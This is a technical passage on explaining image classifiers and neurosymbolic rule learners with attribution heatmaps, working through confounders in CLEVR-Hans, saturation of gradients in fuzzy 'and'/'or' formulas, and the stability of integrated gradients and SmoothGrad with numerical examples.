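Imagine two models that classify the same training picture, which contains a large gray cube and a large cylinder. One relies on the color and the other follows the true rule. Their attributions for the cube might be:

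| Fact about the cube | Model that relies on gray | Model that follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| gray | 0.25 | 0 |
| large | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| cube | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Largest | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The cube is equally bright in both heatmaps, whether the object score is the largest attribution or the sum. Someone who knows the rule would expect a bright cube and so approve of both. Pooling discards the evidence that one model is wrong, which is in the separate facts.

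Stammer and colleagues found the same problem in a simpler dataset, ColorMNIST, where each handwritten digit has its own color in training. A small convolutional network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but only 23% on test pictures with different colors. In one example, it classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the color of the training nines. The heatmap highlighted the strokes of the zero, which was the right region.

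When the object score is the largest attribution, an easy remedy is to print the name of the fact that produced it. The label "gray" next to the bright cube would have made the problem obvious immediately.

An object heatmap can still expose other mistakes. If a model had learned that a large gray cube is enough for class 1, the cylinder would be dark. If a confounder such as a watermark had its own object mask, it would be bright.

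Interpreting even the scores for single facts requires knowing which facts should matter, and it is easy to get this wrong. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) say that an explanation consisting of a small cube and a small metal sphere recovers the class rule. But the rule requires the cube to be metal, and the metal sphere is the confounder.

### Short explanations without clean data

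Turan and colleagues also tested whether a model that must justify itself with a few facts would avoid confounders. In their system, one network selects 12 entries from a list of object concepts, and another network classifies the picture from those entries alone. During training, a third network selects misleading entries, so that the classifier learns to resist them. They trained it on CLEVR-Hans3, the three-class version, with different shares of clean pictures:

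| Clean pictures in the data | Validation (confounded) | Test (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.44 | 94.21 |
| 1% (105 pictures) | 99.37 | 97.11 |
| 5% (525 pictures) | 99.59 | 98.88 |
| 20% (2,100 pictures) | 99.37 | 98.82 |

Without clean pictures, a gap of about five points remained. A neural network that used the full list of concepts scored slightly higher on the test, at 95.04%, although Turan and colleagues write that their system had the highest test accuracy in every setting. An explanation limited to 12 entries can still include "gray".

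Every training picture of class 1 contained both the shape and the color, so nothing in the training data favored shape over color. In this experiment, the missing information came from clean pictures, and 105 of them were enough to close more than half of the gap. In the experiments of Stammer and colleagues, it came from a user who knew the rule.

### Why rule learners avoided the confounder

Two systems that learn logical rules did well on CLEVR-Hans3 without such help. NEUMANN reached 97.43% on the test pictures, and αILP, an earlier differentiable rule learner whose perception module NEUMANN reuses, reached 97.52%. Their validation accuracies were close to their test accuracies, at 96.67% and 97.5% respectively. NEUMANN's rule for class 1 does not include the color gray.

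*Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) attributes NEUMANN's success to a perception network trained on the original CLEVR pictures and to carefully designed background knowledge. The perception network cannot be the whole explanation, because the object-based model of Stammer and colleagues also used slot attention trained on CLEVR and still learned to rely on the color gray.

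Shindo and colleagues point to the size of the rules. Their search starts from a very general rule and adds conditions step by step. They begin with a few steps and increase the number while monitoring validation accuracy. No picture outside class 1 contains both a large cube and a large cylinder, so those two conditions already separate the classes. Adding "and the cube is gray" would not improve accuracy on the training or validation pictures, so the search can stop before adding it. Neural network training does not favor fewer conditions in this way, so a network can use size, shape and color together if that lowers its loss.

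The validation pictures could not have ruled out a rule that includes gray, because their cubes are gray too. The preference for short rules kept gray out, because the confounder in CLEVR-Hans makes the rule longer. If instead every training picture of class 1 contained a purple object and no other picture did, a search for short rules would return the confounder, because the rule "there is a purple object" needs one property and the true rule needs four.

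The rule learners' accuracies are also not strictly comparable with those of the neural models. Shindo and colleagues trained on a separate yes-or-no task for each class and averaged the results, whereas Stammer and colleagues' models had to choose among three classes.

In *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) show how much these results depend on perception. They combined a differentiable rule learner with a perception network that had object labels for only some of the training pictures. Using image features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, the system reached 98.4% on the clean test of CLEVR-Hans3 with 15% of the pictures labelled and 97.0% with 5% labelled. With 1% labelled, it reached only 71.2%, and results varied widely between runs. With an ordinary convolutional network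 instead of DINOv2, the system reached 72.5% with 15% of the pictures labelled and needed 75% labelled to reach 97.3%.

Even with labels for only 1% of the pictures, accuracy was just 1.6 points higher on the training pictures than on the test pictures. A small gap doesn't show that a model has learned the right rule, because the model may do equally poorly on both sets. On CLEVR-Hans7, Tiwari and colleagues reached 89.07% accuracy with 15% of the labels. The same rule learner reached only 93.56% when given the true object properties, so some of its errors in that case came from the rules.

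### Explanations of game-playing agents

The logic agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained for the game Getout has a readable rule for moving right when it does not have the key and the key is to its right. Those two facts had large gradients in the moment described earlier. The gradients showed which of the agent's rules and which objects mattered at that moment, but they revealed nothing surprising about what it had learned.

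The neural agent has no such rule to compare with. The key's horizontal velocity had a gradient of 1.21 at the same moment, but Delfosse and colleagues regard it as irrelevant to the agent's move.

This large gradient may be left over from before training. If the key never moves, its velocity is zero throughout training. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights for the velocity would keep roughly their random starting values. The gradient could then be large even though the velocity had never influenced any move. Gradient times input would give the velocity a score of zero. The value of 1.21 would still describe a real weakness, because the agent might behave erratically if a key did move, but it would not explain why the agent moved right.

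Other results from the same work suggest that the neural agent had learned something brittle. When Delfosse and colleagues moved the trained agents to a larger level with five enemies, the logic agent's average return was 3.60 and the neural agent's was −20.88, not much better than the −22.5 of random play. They did not test whether changing the key's velocity would have changed the neural agent's action, so these results do not show that the velocity was responsible for the neural agent's low return.

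### How much ordinary classifiers rely on context

A classifier of photographs has no separate entry for "gray", but masks can show whether it relies on the object or its surroundings. Adhikari, Mopuri and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, divide the total attribution of a picture into two shares:

$$V_O = \frac{\sum_p A_p M_p}{\sum_p A_p}, \qquad V_C = \frac{\sum_p A_p (1 - M_p)}{\sum_p A_p}.$$

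$A_p$ is the attribution at pixel $p$, and $M_p$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. $V_O$ is the object's share of the attribution, $V_C$ is the context's share, and the two add up to 1.

They compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on a large set of photographs and the other on a much smaller set. The two were equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, at 95.9% and 95.8%, but the context's share of the attribution was below 40% for the first and above 60% for the second. When the object appeared on a background from another class chosen at random, accuracy fell to 83.8% for the first and 76.2% for the second. The attribution shares had revealed a difference that the ordinary test missed, much as the fact scores did in CLEVR-Hans, and the test with changed backgrounds confirmed it.

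The percentages are hard to interpret. When Adhikari and colleagues replaced the background with black, the context still received more than 30% of the attribution. Noise and a uniform average color gave similar results. A context share just below 40% therefore does not mean that context accounts for almost 40% of the decision. Adhikari and colleagues think attribution methods assign importance to pixels unrelated to the class. Coarse heatmaps that spill over the object's outline would have the same effect.

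The context's share was also larger in misclassified pictures, by about 20% in the set with changed backgrounds. This does not establish that context caused the errors, because the attributions were for the class that the network predicted, which in a misclassified picture is not the object's class. If a network labels a photograph of a dog on a beach as "coast", most of the evidence for that label should lie outside the dog.

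The opposite happened with one photograph of a sofa, where the heatmap highlighted the sofa but the network's predictions included "lakeside" and "coast". As with the gray cube, highlighting an object does not guarantee that the network used it for the right reason.

Adhikari and colleagues found that the shares of attribution hardly depended on the size of the object, and concluded that size has little effect on the use of context. But objects with equal shares can differ greatly in attribution per pixel. An object that receives 65% of the attribution gets 1.6 times the picture's average per pixel if it fills 40% of the picture, and 4.3 times the average if it fills 15%.

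### Which context an object detector uses

A single attribution share shows that context matters but doesn't identify what in the context is responsible. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that draw a box or outline around each object. Ordinary heatmaps for these networks often look like the box or outline itself, so they add little information.

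Dreyer and colleagues therefore computed a separate heatmap for each internal channel of the network. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern, such as a giraffe's spots, at different positions. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to send the relevance of a detection backward through one channel at a time, then calculated the share of positive relevance that fell outside the object. They call this share the channel's context score.

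They also checked the scores against the network's behavior by altering the background and measuring how much each channel's relevance changed. Across four networks, this change correlated with the context score at 0.55 to 0.80, so the scores are a useful but inexact guide to which channels depend on the background.

Dreyer and colleagues used the method to show that YOLOv6, a widely used object detector, relied partly on dogs to detect frisbees. When they painted over the dog in one photograph, the detector no longer found the frisbee. They then switched off the detector's channels for dogs on a larger set of pictures. The internal score for "frisbee" fell by about 6% when a dog was present and hardly changed when there was none. This second test is better evidence that the detector relies on dogs in general, but it also shows that the effect was usually small. A drop of this size can still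 make the detector miss a frisbee if the score was already close to the threshold.

The detector's surfboard score depended on people in a similar way. Switching off channels for people lowered the surfboard score more than switching off channels for surfboards lowered the person score. The detector could use people as a clue to surfboards because a person appears in 97% of the training pictures with a surfboard. Surfboards were of little use for finding people, since they appear in only 5% of the training pictures with a person.

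## When is the gradient near zero although the object matters?

An object can be necessary for a classification and still be dark in the heatmap, because the score can be flat around the input, which is called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but the derivative is only 0.034. Integrated gradients, which average the derivative along the path from the baseline, recover the full 0.993.

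Completeness means that the attributions from integrated gradients sum to the difference between the classifier's score at the input and its score at the baseline. If there is only one input variable, it gets the whole difference, but with several objects only the total is fixed, and one of them may still get almost nothing. An object-based classifier can saturate in its "or", in its "and", or in the function that produces its final score, and integrated gradients help more in some of these cases than in others.

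### Two objects, either of which is enough

Suppose the rule is "there is a large cube", and the scene has two cubes that each satisfy it with a value of 0.99. A common formula for "or" is the probability that at least one of two independent statements is true:

$$S(a,b) = 1-(1-a)(1-b), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = 1-b.$$

With both cubes in the picture, the score is 0.9999 and the derivative for each cube is 0.01. Removing one cube lowers the score only to 0.99, while removing both lowers it to 0. The derivatives correctly describe small changes, since neither cube has much effect while the other is there. But someone who read them as measures of importance would conclude that nothing in the picture drove the decision. With a third such cube, the derivatives would fall to 0.0001.

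Rescaling the heatmap would make both cubes fully bright and hide the problem only if the rule needs no other object. Suppose the rule also requires a large cylinder, and the scene has one with a value of 0.99. DeepProbLog, which computes exact probabilities, would return a score of 0.990. The derivative would be 0.9999 for the cylinder and 0.0099 for each cube, so the cylinder would be about 100 times as bright as each cube, although the class requires both a cube and a cylinder.

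The cylinder's gradient could also be near zero in a cruder system that multiplies each cube's value by the cylinder's, then combines the two groundings with the formula above as if they were independent. The cylinder's derivative would be only 0.039, although removing the cylinder takes the score to zero. The derivative is small because the formula treats each grounding as a backup for the other, even though both depend on the same cylinder.

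Integrated gradients from a zero baseline work well with this "or". For the two cubes alone, each derivative falls from 1 at the baseline to 0.01 at the actual input and averages 0.505, so each cube's attribution is 0.50. When the rule also requires the cylinder, integrated gradients of the exact probability are 0.66 for the cylinder and 0.17 for each cube, close to the Shapley values of 2/3 and 1/6 for the same kind of scene.

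### How NEUMANN's "or" hides the second object

NEUMANN's soft disjunction does not make both cubes dark. It stays close to the maximum, so the object with the highest value gets most of the gradient. Suppose the two cubes have values of 0.99 and 0.95 and $\gamma$ is 0.01, as in the worked example. The derivative for the first cube is

$$\pi_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.99-0.95)/0.01}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.982,$$

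which leaves 0.018 for the second. The second cube practically disappears from the heatmap because the perception network was slightly less confident about it.

The table shows how quickly this happens as the second cube's value falls while the first stays at 0.99. Each cell gives the first cube's number, then the second's.

| Value of the second cube | Derivatives | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
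|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.61, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.82, 0.16 | 0.51, 0.47 |
| 0.89 | 1.00, 0.00005 | 0.92, 0.06 | 0.54, 0.44 |

Integrated gradients only partly solve this problem. At point $\alpha$ on the path, the cubes in the third row have values $0.99\alpha$ and $0.95\alpha$. They start out equal, so the second cube initially gets half of the gradient. By the middle of the path, the values differ by 0.02 and the second cube's share has dropped to 0.12. Its average share over the whole path is 0.17, which gives it an attribution of 0.16.

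This unequal split does not violate the symmetry axiom for attribution methods. As Wang and colleagues state it, two interchangeable inputs must get equal scores only if they have equal values in both the actual input and the baseline. The axiom therefore requires equal scores for two cubes at 0.99, but not for cubes at 0.99 and 0.95.

The result also depends on the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the usual straight path increases all features uniformly from the baseline, and proposes a path that adds an image's dominant structures first. One could instead add the two cubes one at a time. If the first cube is added first, it gets 0.983 and the second gets 0.0002. In the opposite order, the first gets 0.040 and the second gets 0.943. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values, 0.51 for the first cube and 0.47 for the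 second.

The raw gradient's heatmap would mislead a reader who wants to know what the decision depended on, because removing the bright cube only lowers the score from 0.990 to 0.950. It is reasonable for a reader who wants only a sufficient reason for the decision, since one large cube is enough to prove that there is a large cube and the heatmap shows the best example. The reader also can't tell from the heatmap that anything was left out. With the probabilistic "or", a score near 1 with derivatives near 0.01 is a sign of saturation, but that sign is missing here because the largest derivative is 0.98.

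A larger $\gamma$ would divide the gradient more evenly but move the soft disjunction further from the maximum. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the derivatives would be 0.60 and 0.40, but the score would rise to 1.04, and a scene with ninety groundings, all false, would score 0.45.

Rounding the facts to 0 or 1, as Stammer and colleagues did for shape, size and color, would make the cubes' values equal. NEUMANN's soft disjunction would then give each cube half of the gradient, while the probabilistic "or" would give each a derivative of exactly zero.

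### Other ways to compute "or"

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) is the most detailed study of these derivatives. It examines which formulas are suitable for training neural networks with logical rules, and describes two ways a formula can lose the gradient. Its derivative can vanish, meaning it is zero over a whole range of inputs, or the formula can be "single-passing", meaning at most one input has a nonzero derivative at a time.

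The minimum and maximum are both single-passing, meaning that each gives a nonzero gradient to at most one of its inputs. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that any combination of single-passing functions is also single-passing. A program built only from minimums and maximums would therefore give a nonzero gradient to at most one fact in the scene. Its heatmap for the cube-and-cylinder rule could highlight only one object, even though the rule requires two.

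Another formula, the bounded sum, adds the values and caps the result at 1. Its derivatives are all zero when the values add up to more than 1. For $n$ inputs, the derivatives are nonzero for only $1/n!$ of the possible combinations of values, which is half for two inputs and about 4% for four.

The next table compares four formulas for cubes with values of 0.99 and 0.95:

| Formula for "or" | Score | Derivatives | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
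|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.990 | 1, 0 | 0.99, 0 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| NEUMANN's soft disjunction, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0.990 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.82, 0.16 | 0.51, 0.47 |
| Probabilistic "or" | 0.9995 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| Bounded sum | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.52, 0.48 |

Integrated gradients fully correct the attributions for the two formulas that level off near 1, but not for the maximum. The first cube has the higher value at every point on the straight path, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley values are almost the same for all four formulas because they depend only on the scores with each cube present or absent, and those scores barely differ between formulas.

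Formulas that work well for training can be misleading in explanations. Van Krieken and colleagues find the derivative of the probabilistic "or" intuitive, since training then raises one alternative if the other is not yet true. Once one is true, the other doesn't need to change, so its derivative should be small. But in an explanation, when two objects each make the "or" true, these small derivatives make both look unimportant. Van Krieken and colleagues also consider the maximum a reasonable choice for "there is", with the downside that it uses only one input even when several satisfy the condition.

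### When two required facts are missing

"And" can also saturate when its value is near zero. In the rejected picture with two missing properties, `size(obj1,large)` and `shape(obj2,cylinder)` both have values of 0.02 and derivatives of about 0.018. The other two required facts have values of 0.90 and 0.98, so the product is 0.0004. In the full program, the soft disjunction also divides the gradient about equally among six groundings with values near zero, which reduces the largest derivative to about 0.003. The heatmap is blank on the brightness scale of an accepted picture.

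The derivatives greatly underestimate how much the product would rise if the missing facts became true. If both facts rose to 1, the product would rise to 0.88, but multiplying each derivative by the change in its fact and adding the results predicts a rise of only 0.035. Van Krieken and colleagues criticize the product because its derivatives are low when both inputs are small, which is when the conjunction is furthest from true.

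A blank heatmap does not explain why the model rejected the picture. Taking the logarithm of the product works better, because

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log \prod_k x_k = \frac{1}{x_j}.$$

The derivatives are now 50 for each missing fact, 1.1 for the cube's shape and 1.0 for the size of object 2. Taking the logarithm divides all the original derivatives by the same number, so for this one grounding, rescaling the original heatmap to full brightness would give the same picture. The method fails if a fact is exactly zero, since the logarithm is then undefined. *logLTN* (2023) also computes a fuzzy logic in logarithms, but to improve training and numerical stability.

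Integrated gradients from a zero baseline do not help, because the whole score they divide is only 0.0004. They help if the baseline is a scene that satisfies the rule, with all four facts at 1. The score drops by almost 1 from this baseline to the actual picture, and integrated gradients correctly attribute almost all of the drop to the two missing facts. Each missing fact gets −0.48, the cube's shape gets −0.03 and the size of object 2 gets −0.01. However, the analyst has to decide in advance which object should have been the cube and which the cylinder, and a different choice would shift the attribution to different facts.

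With some formulas for "and", the gradient can even be exactly zero. The Łukasiewicz version for four facts adds their values, subtracts 3 and replaces any negative result with 0. If only one fact is missing, the values might be 0.02, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.92. They add up to 2.82, so the score and all its derivatives are zero. The score is also zero everywhere on the straight path from the zero baseline, so the integrated gradients are zero too. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes the same failure in neural networks. If the path never leaves a flat region, the integrated gradients are zero, and smooth activation functions only replace the zeros with very small numbers. A baseline with all four facts at 1 would again help, because it lies outside the flat region.

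### When the output is close to 1

NEUMANN uses the result of its logic directly as the class score, but most neural classifiers pass their final values through a sigmoid or a softmax to get probabilities. Suppose a neural reasoning module starts at −3, adds 4 for a large cube and 4 for a large cylinder, and applies a sigmoid to the total $z$. With both objects present, $z$ is 5 and the probability $p$ is 0.993. The derivative of the sigmoid is

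$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p) \approx 0.0066,$$

so the derivative of the probability is about 0.027 for each object. Removing one object lowers the probability to 0.73, and removing both lowers it to 0.05.

Differentiating $z$, the score before the sigmoid, instead of the probability $p$ gives 4 for each object. Integrated gradients of $p$ from a baseline without either object give 0.47 each. Both methods avoid the saturation in this case, but the 0.47 is a share of the probability, while the 4 is in points of $z$.

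The sigmoid multiplies all derivatives for one picture by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of the objects. Heatmaps made with and without the sigmoid would be identical after rescaling. The factor matters when comparing pictures, because it is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99. If an analyst used the same brightness scale for both pictures, objects with equal gradients before the sigmoid would look about 25 times less important in the more confidently classified one.

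With a softmax, the probability of "cat" also depends on the values for other classes, such as "dog" in the photograph of the cat and the dog. Differentiating the value for "cat" before the softmax avoids the small factor, but it shows only what raised that value, which may not be what made it higher than the value for "dog". Differentiating the value for "cat" minus the value for "dog" accounts for effects on both and still avoids saturation in the softmax.

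This also matters when training on explanations, because a penalty on the derivative of a probability could become tiny just because the model was confident, even if it still relied on the wrong feature. The penalty that Stammer and colleagues used against the color gray is less prone to this because it uses the derivative of the sum of the logarithms of all class scores. For two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the derivative of that sum with respect to $z$ is $1-2p$, which is close to −1 when $p$ is close to 1.

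### Saturation in trained networks

Differentiating before the softmax does not fully solve the problem, because earlier layers can saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues raised the brightness of thirty random photographs from zero to normal and tracked the probability that the Inception network gave to each photograph's top class. For most photographs, this probability leveled off by a fifth of normal brightness, even when its final value was well below 1. The values before the softmax and the outputs of the intermediate layers also leveled off.

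A good classifier should recognize a camera in a slightly darker photograph, so its output should not depend much on overall brightness. Individual pixels could still have large gradients that cancel out. A curve that flattens with brightness therefore does not by itself show that the gradients miss important objects.

Stronger evidence comes from a photograph that the network classified as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with high gradients were to the left of or above the camera. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the classification did not depend on them. In darker versions of the photograph, the gradients were much larger and lay mostly on the camera.

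They also compared the two methods on 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, choosing photographs in which removing the contents of the box greatly lowered the score. In 82 of them, integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box than the raw gradient did. The improvement was fairly consistent but not large, with an average difference of 8.4 percentage points.

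The contrast was sharper in a language model that predicted the next word. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, while its integrated gradient was 0.66. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well. If so, saturation can occur even in a highly accurate network.

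Researchers still treat saturation as a practical problem. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looks for the internal connections that make language models overstate their confidence. Because a fully activated neuron can have a gradient near zero even if it is critical to the output, the paper averages gradients along a path from a corrupted version of the input to the original.

Kapishnikov and colleagues, who developed XRAI, built a test in which the raw gradient always fails and integrated gradients sometimes do. The "image" has two pixels, with values from 0 to 255. The classifier's score is 1 when both pixels are 127. At the other points of a 20 × 20 grid, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.5, and a smooth surface connects the points. Both pixels are equally important at the peak, because moving either one away from 127 makes the score drop sharply. But the surface is level there,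 so both gradients are zero. NEUMANN's rules cannot produce such a peak because their score never falls when a fact's value rises, but a neural reasoning module could.

Completeness keeps integrated gradients from giving zero to both pixels, but on some of the random surfaces the method gave one pixel nearly all the credit and the other none. The split depended on the slopes the path crossed far from the peak. Kapishnikov and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because behavior far away should not affect the explanation of a particular input. Yet any method that avoids the zero gradient at a flat spot has to use the function's behavior elsewhere, and the analyst has to decide which other inputs are relevant. Because the surfaces are random, the test shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens in trained classifiers.

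Summing over regions, as XRAI does, solves the problem if both pixels belong to the same object, because the total doesn't depend on how the method divides it between them. If they belong to different objects, the sums are as uneven as the pixel values, and one of two equally important objects still gets a score near zero.

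## How far do noise and perception errors move the scores?

A small change in a picture can move the bright spot in the heatmap from one object to another while barely changing the class score. In the earlier scene with two large cubes, where the rule requires only one, the cubes had values of 0.99 and 0.95. Suppose that under slightly different lighting, the perception network returns 0.93 and 0.96. With NEUMANN's soft disjunction at $\gamma = 0.01$, the class score falls only from 0.990 to 0.960, but the first cube's derivative drops from 0.98 to 0.05, so the heatmap highlights the second cube instead of the first.

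| Measure | Before: cube 1, cube 2 | After: cube 1, cube 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.96 |
| Derivative, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| Derivative, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.43, 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0.82, 0.16 | 0.20, 0.75 |
| Shapley value, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0.51, 0.47 | 0.46, 0.49 |

Integrated gradients are only a little steadier than the derivative. The Shapley values change by at most 0.05 because the class scores they depend on vary little.

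The jump happens only when two objects could satisfy the same part of the rule. In the scene with one large cube and one large cylinder, lowering all four required values by 0.03 would reduce the cube's object score from 0.857 to 0.778 and the cylinder's from 0.838 to 0.760, and both would still be bright.

### The choice of γ

Raising $\gamma$ to 0.1 makes the change much smaller, as the table shows, but it also inflates the class scores, to 1.04 and 1.02 for the two pictures. With two objects, the excess can reach $\gamma \log 2$, which is 0.007 at $\gamma = 0.01$ and 0.069 at $\gamma = 0.1$.

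Shindo and colleagues define $\gamma$ only as a positive smoothing parameter, and the 0.01 in these examples is illustrative. Anyone who publishes such heatmaps should state the value, since it affects how easily the brightness can jump. Classifying with a small $\gamma$ and computing the heatmap with a larger one would make the heatmap steadier, but the heatmap would then explain a slightly different function from the one that made the decision.

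The probabilistic "or" avoids the large jump in the derivatives, but the picture still changes a lot. The derivatives for the two cubes go from 0.05 and 0.01 to 0.04 and 0.07, a change of at most 0.06. They are small because the function is saturated. After rescaling, the first cube drops from full brightness to 57%, and the second rises from 20% to full brightness.

### Why the derivative moves more than the score

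The derivatives of the soft disjunction are never negative and add up to 1. The score therefore can't change by more than the largest change in any of the values. The derivatives have no such limit. With two objects whose values differ by $d$, the first object's derivative is

$$\pi_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\gamma}}, \qquad \frac{d\pi_1}{dd} = \frac{\pi_1(1-\pi_1)}{\gamma} \le \frac{1}{4\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.01$ the limit is 25, so a change of 0.01 in the difference can move the derivative by almost 0.25.

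The rate at which a derivative changes is the curvature of the function. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, connect curvature to the stability of heatmaps. For a model with one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, they prove that

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\; \lVert w \rVert^2\; \lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

The gradient can change a lot only if $H$ bends sharply or the weights are large. For the two cubes, the curvature is at most 25 and the squared length of the weight vector $(1,-1)$ is 2, so the gradient can change by at most 50 times as much as the values. A small change in the values may still have little effect on the gradient where the curvature is high. Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar limit for integrated gradients, which also depends on the distance from the baseline.

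An input change can affect the score without affecting the explanation, or the other way round. When the two cubes have equal values, raising both by the same amount, in the direction $(1,1)$, raises the score without changing the derivatives. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, in the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)$, changes the derivatives but not the score, at least for very small changes.

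### Pixel gradients

Pixel maps have the same problem. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that two similar images with the same prediction could have very different saliency maps. For 1,000 small photographs, the direction of image change that most disturbed the map was close to perpendicular to the one that most disturbed the prediction, so someone could manipulate the explanation without changing the prediction. In a very simple network, the two directions are the same, so an altered map would come with an altered output.

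Ordinary noise can also disturb pixel gradients. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output changes continuously as the input crosses zero, but the derivative jumps between 0 and 1. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the result as sharp fluctuations in the gradient between images that look identical to a person and receive the same class.

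*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still calls sensitivity to small changes a common problem of attribution methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tries to reduce this sensitivity by training networks to have lower curvature.

Bhusal and colleagues compared networks trained with ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training combined with a filter that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Adversarial training uses images altered to cause as much error as possible. The table gives their measure of how much the raw gradient changes relative to the change in the network's output, averaged over 1,000 test images. Lower numbers are better.

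| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (larger photographs) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring recovered some of the stability that adversarial training had lost, but ordinary training scored best on all three datasets. The same was true for integrated gradients. However, this stability measure penalizes a network whose output hardly changes, even if its maps are fairly steady. Adversarial training improved a separate measure, the similarity of the maps before and after adding noise to the image, and blurring improved it further.

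The steadier maps came from different, much less accurate classifiers. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with blurring. The method is therefore of little use to someone who needs to explain an existing classifier.

The classifier's output can also be unstable. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) saved 3,000 photographs in eight ways that differed in file format and compression, then ran a detector of AI-generated images on each version. The detector's probability moved by only 0.0001 for the median photograph, but 33% of the photographs crossed the decision threshold in at least one version. A changed heatmap is therefore evidence of an unstable explanation only if the class score stayed about the same.

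### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose for chest scans, averages the gradients of $N$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\bar e_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_n), \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2).$$

The software library Captum offers the same procedure under the name "Noise Tunnel" and can apply it to other attribution methods, including integrated gradients. The number of copies varies widely between papers. *No Masks Needed* (Ma, Stathaki and Lazarou, 2025) used 5 to outline structures in medical images, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* used about 50.

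For the two cubes, we can add the noise directly to their values. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and many noisy copies, the first cube's average derivative is 0.71 before the change in lighting and 0.34 after it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages are 0.61 and 0.42, close to the results for $\gamma = 0.1$. Unlike a larger $\gamma$, the averaging doesn't change the class score, but it still doesn't prevent the second cube from becoming the brighter one.

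*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the average of the gradients over noisy inputs, if their signs are kept, is the exact gradient of a smoothed model. The smoothed model's output at each point is the original model's average output over noisy versions of that point. The heatmap therefore reflects how the original model behaves on inputs near the picture as well as on the picture itself. More noise makes the heatmap steadier but less specific to the actual input.

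In most copies, one cube gets nearly all the credit, and the first cube has the higher value in about 71% of them. The average of 0.71 also hides this switching, because it suggests that the two cubes share the credit in each copy. The standard deviation of the derivative across the copies, about 0.40, reveals the switching. A related method, VarGrad, maps this variation to show where the gradient is unstable.

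Five copies are too few here because the standard error of the average would be about 0.18, half the difference between 0.71 and 0.34. With 50 copies it would be about 0.06. Extra copies add little running time in NEUMANN, which can process 200 inputs in one batch.

Adding noise to the image instead would also test the perception network. But the order of slots is arbitrary, so slot 1 could hold different objects in different noisy copies, and averaging its scores would mix them. One would have to use the same initial slots for every copy and check that the masks still match.

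### Errors in the list of objects

Larger perception errors can change the list itself. The next table shows what three of them would do to the heatmap in the cube-and-cylinder scene, with $\gamma = 0.01$:

| Perception result | Class score | Object scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 0.771 | cube 0.86, cylinder 0.84, sphere 0 |
| Cube missed | 0.040 | cube 0.69, cylinder 0.04, sphere 0 |
| Cube and cylinder merged | 0.008 | merged object 0.001, sphere 0.02 |
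| Cube split between two slots | 0.771 | parts of the cube 0.83 and 0.03, cylinder 0.84, sphere 0 |

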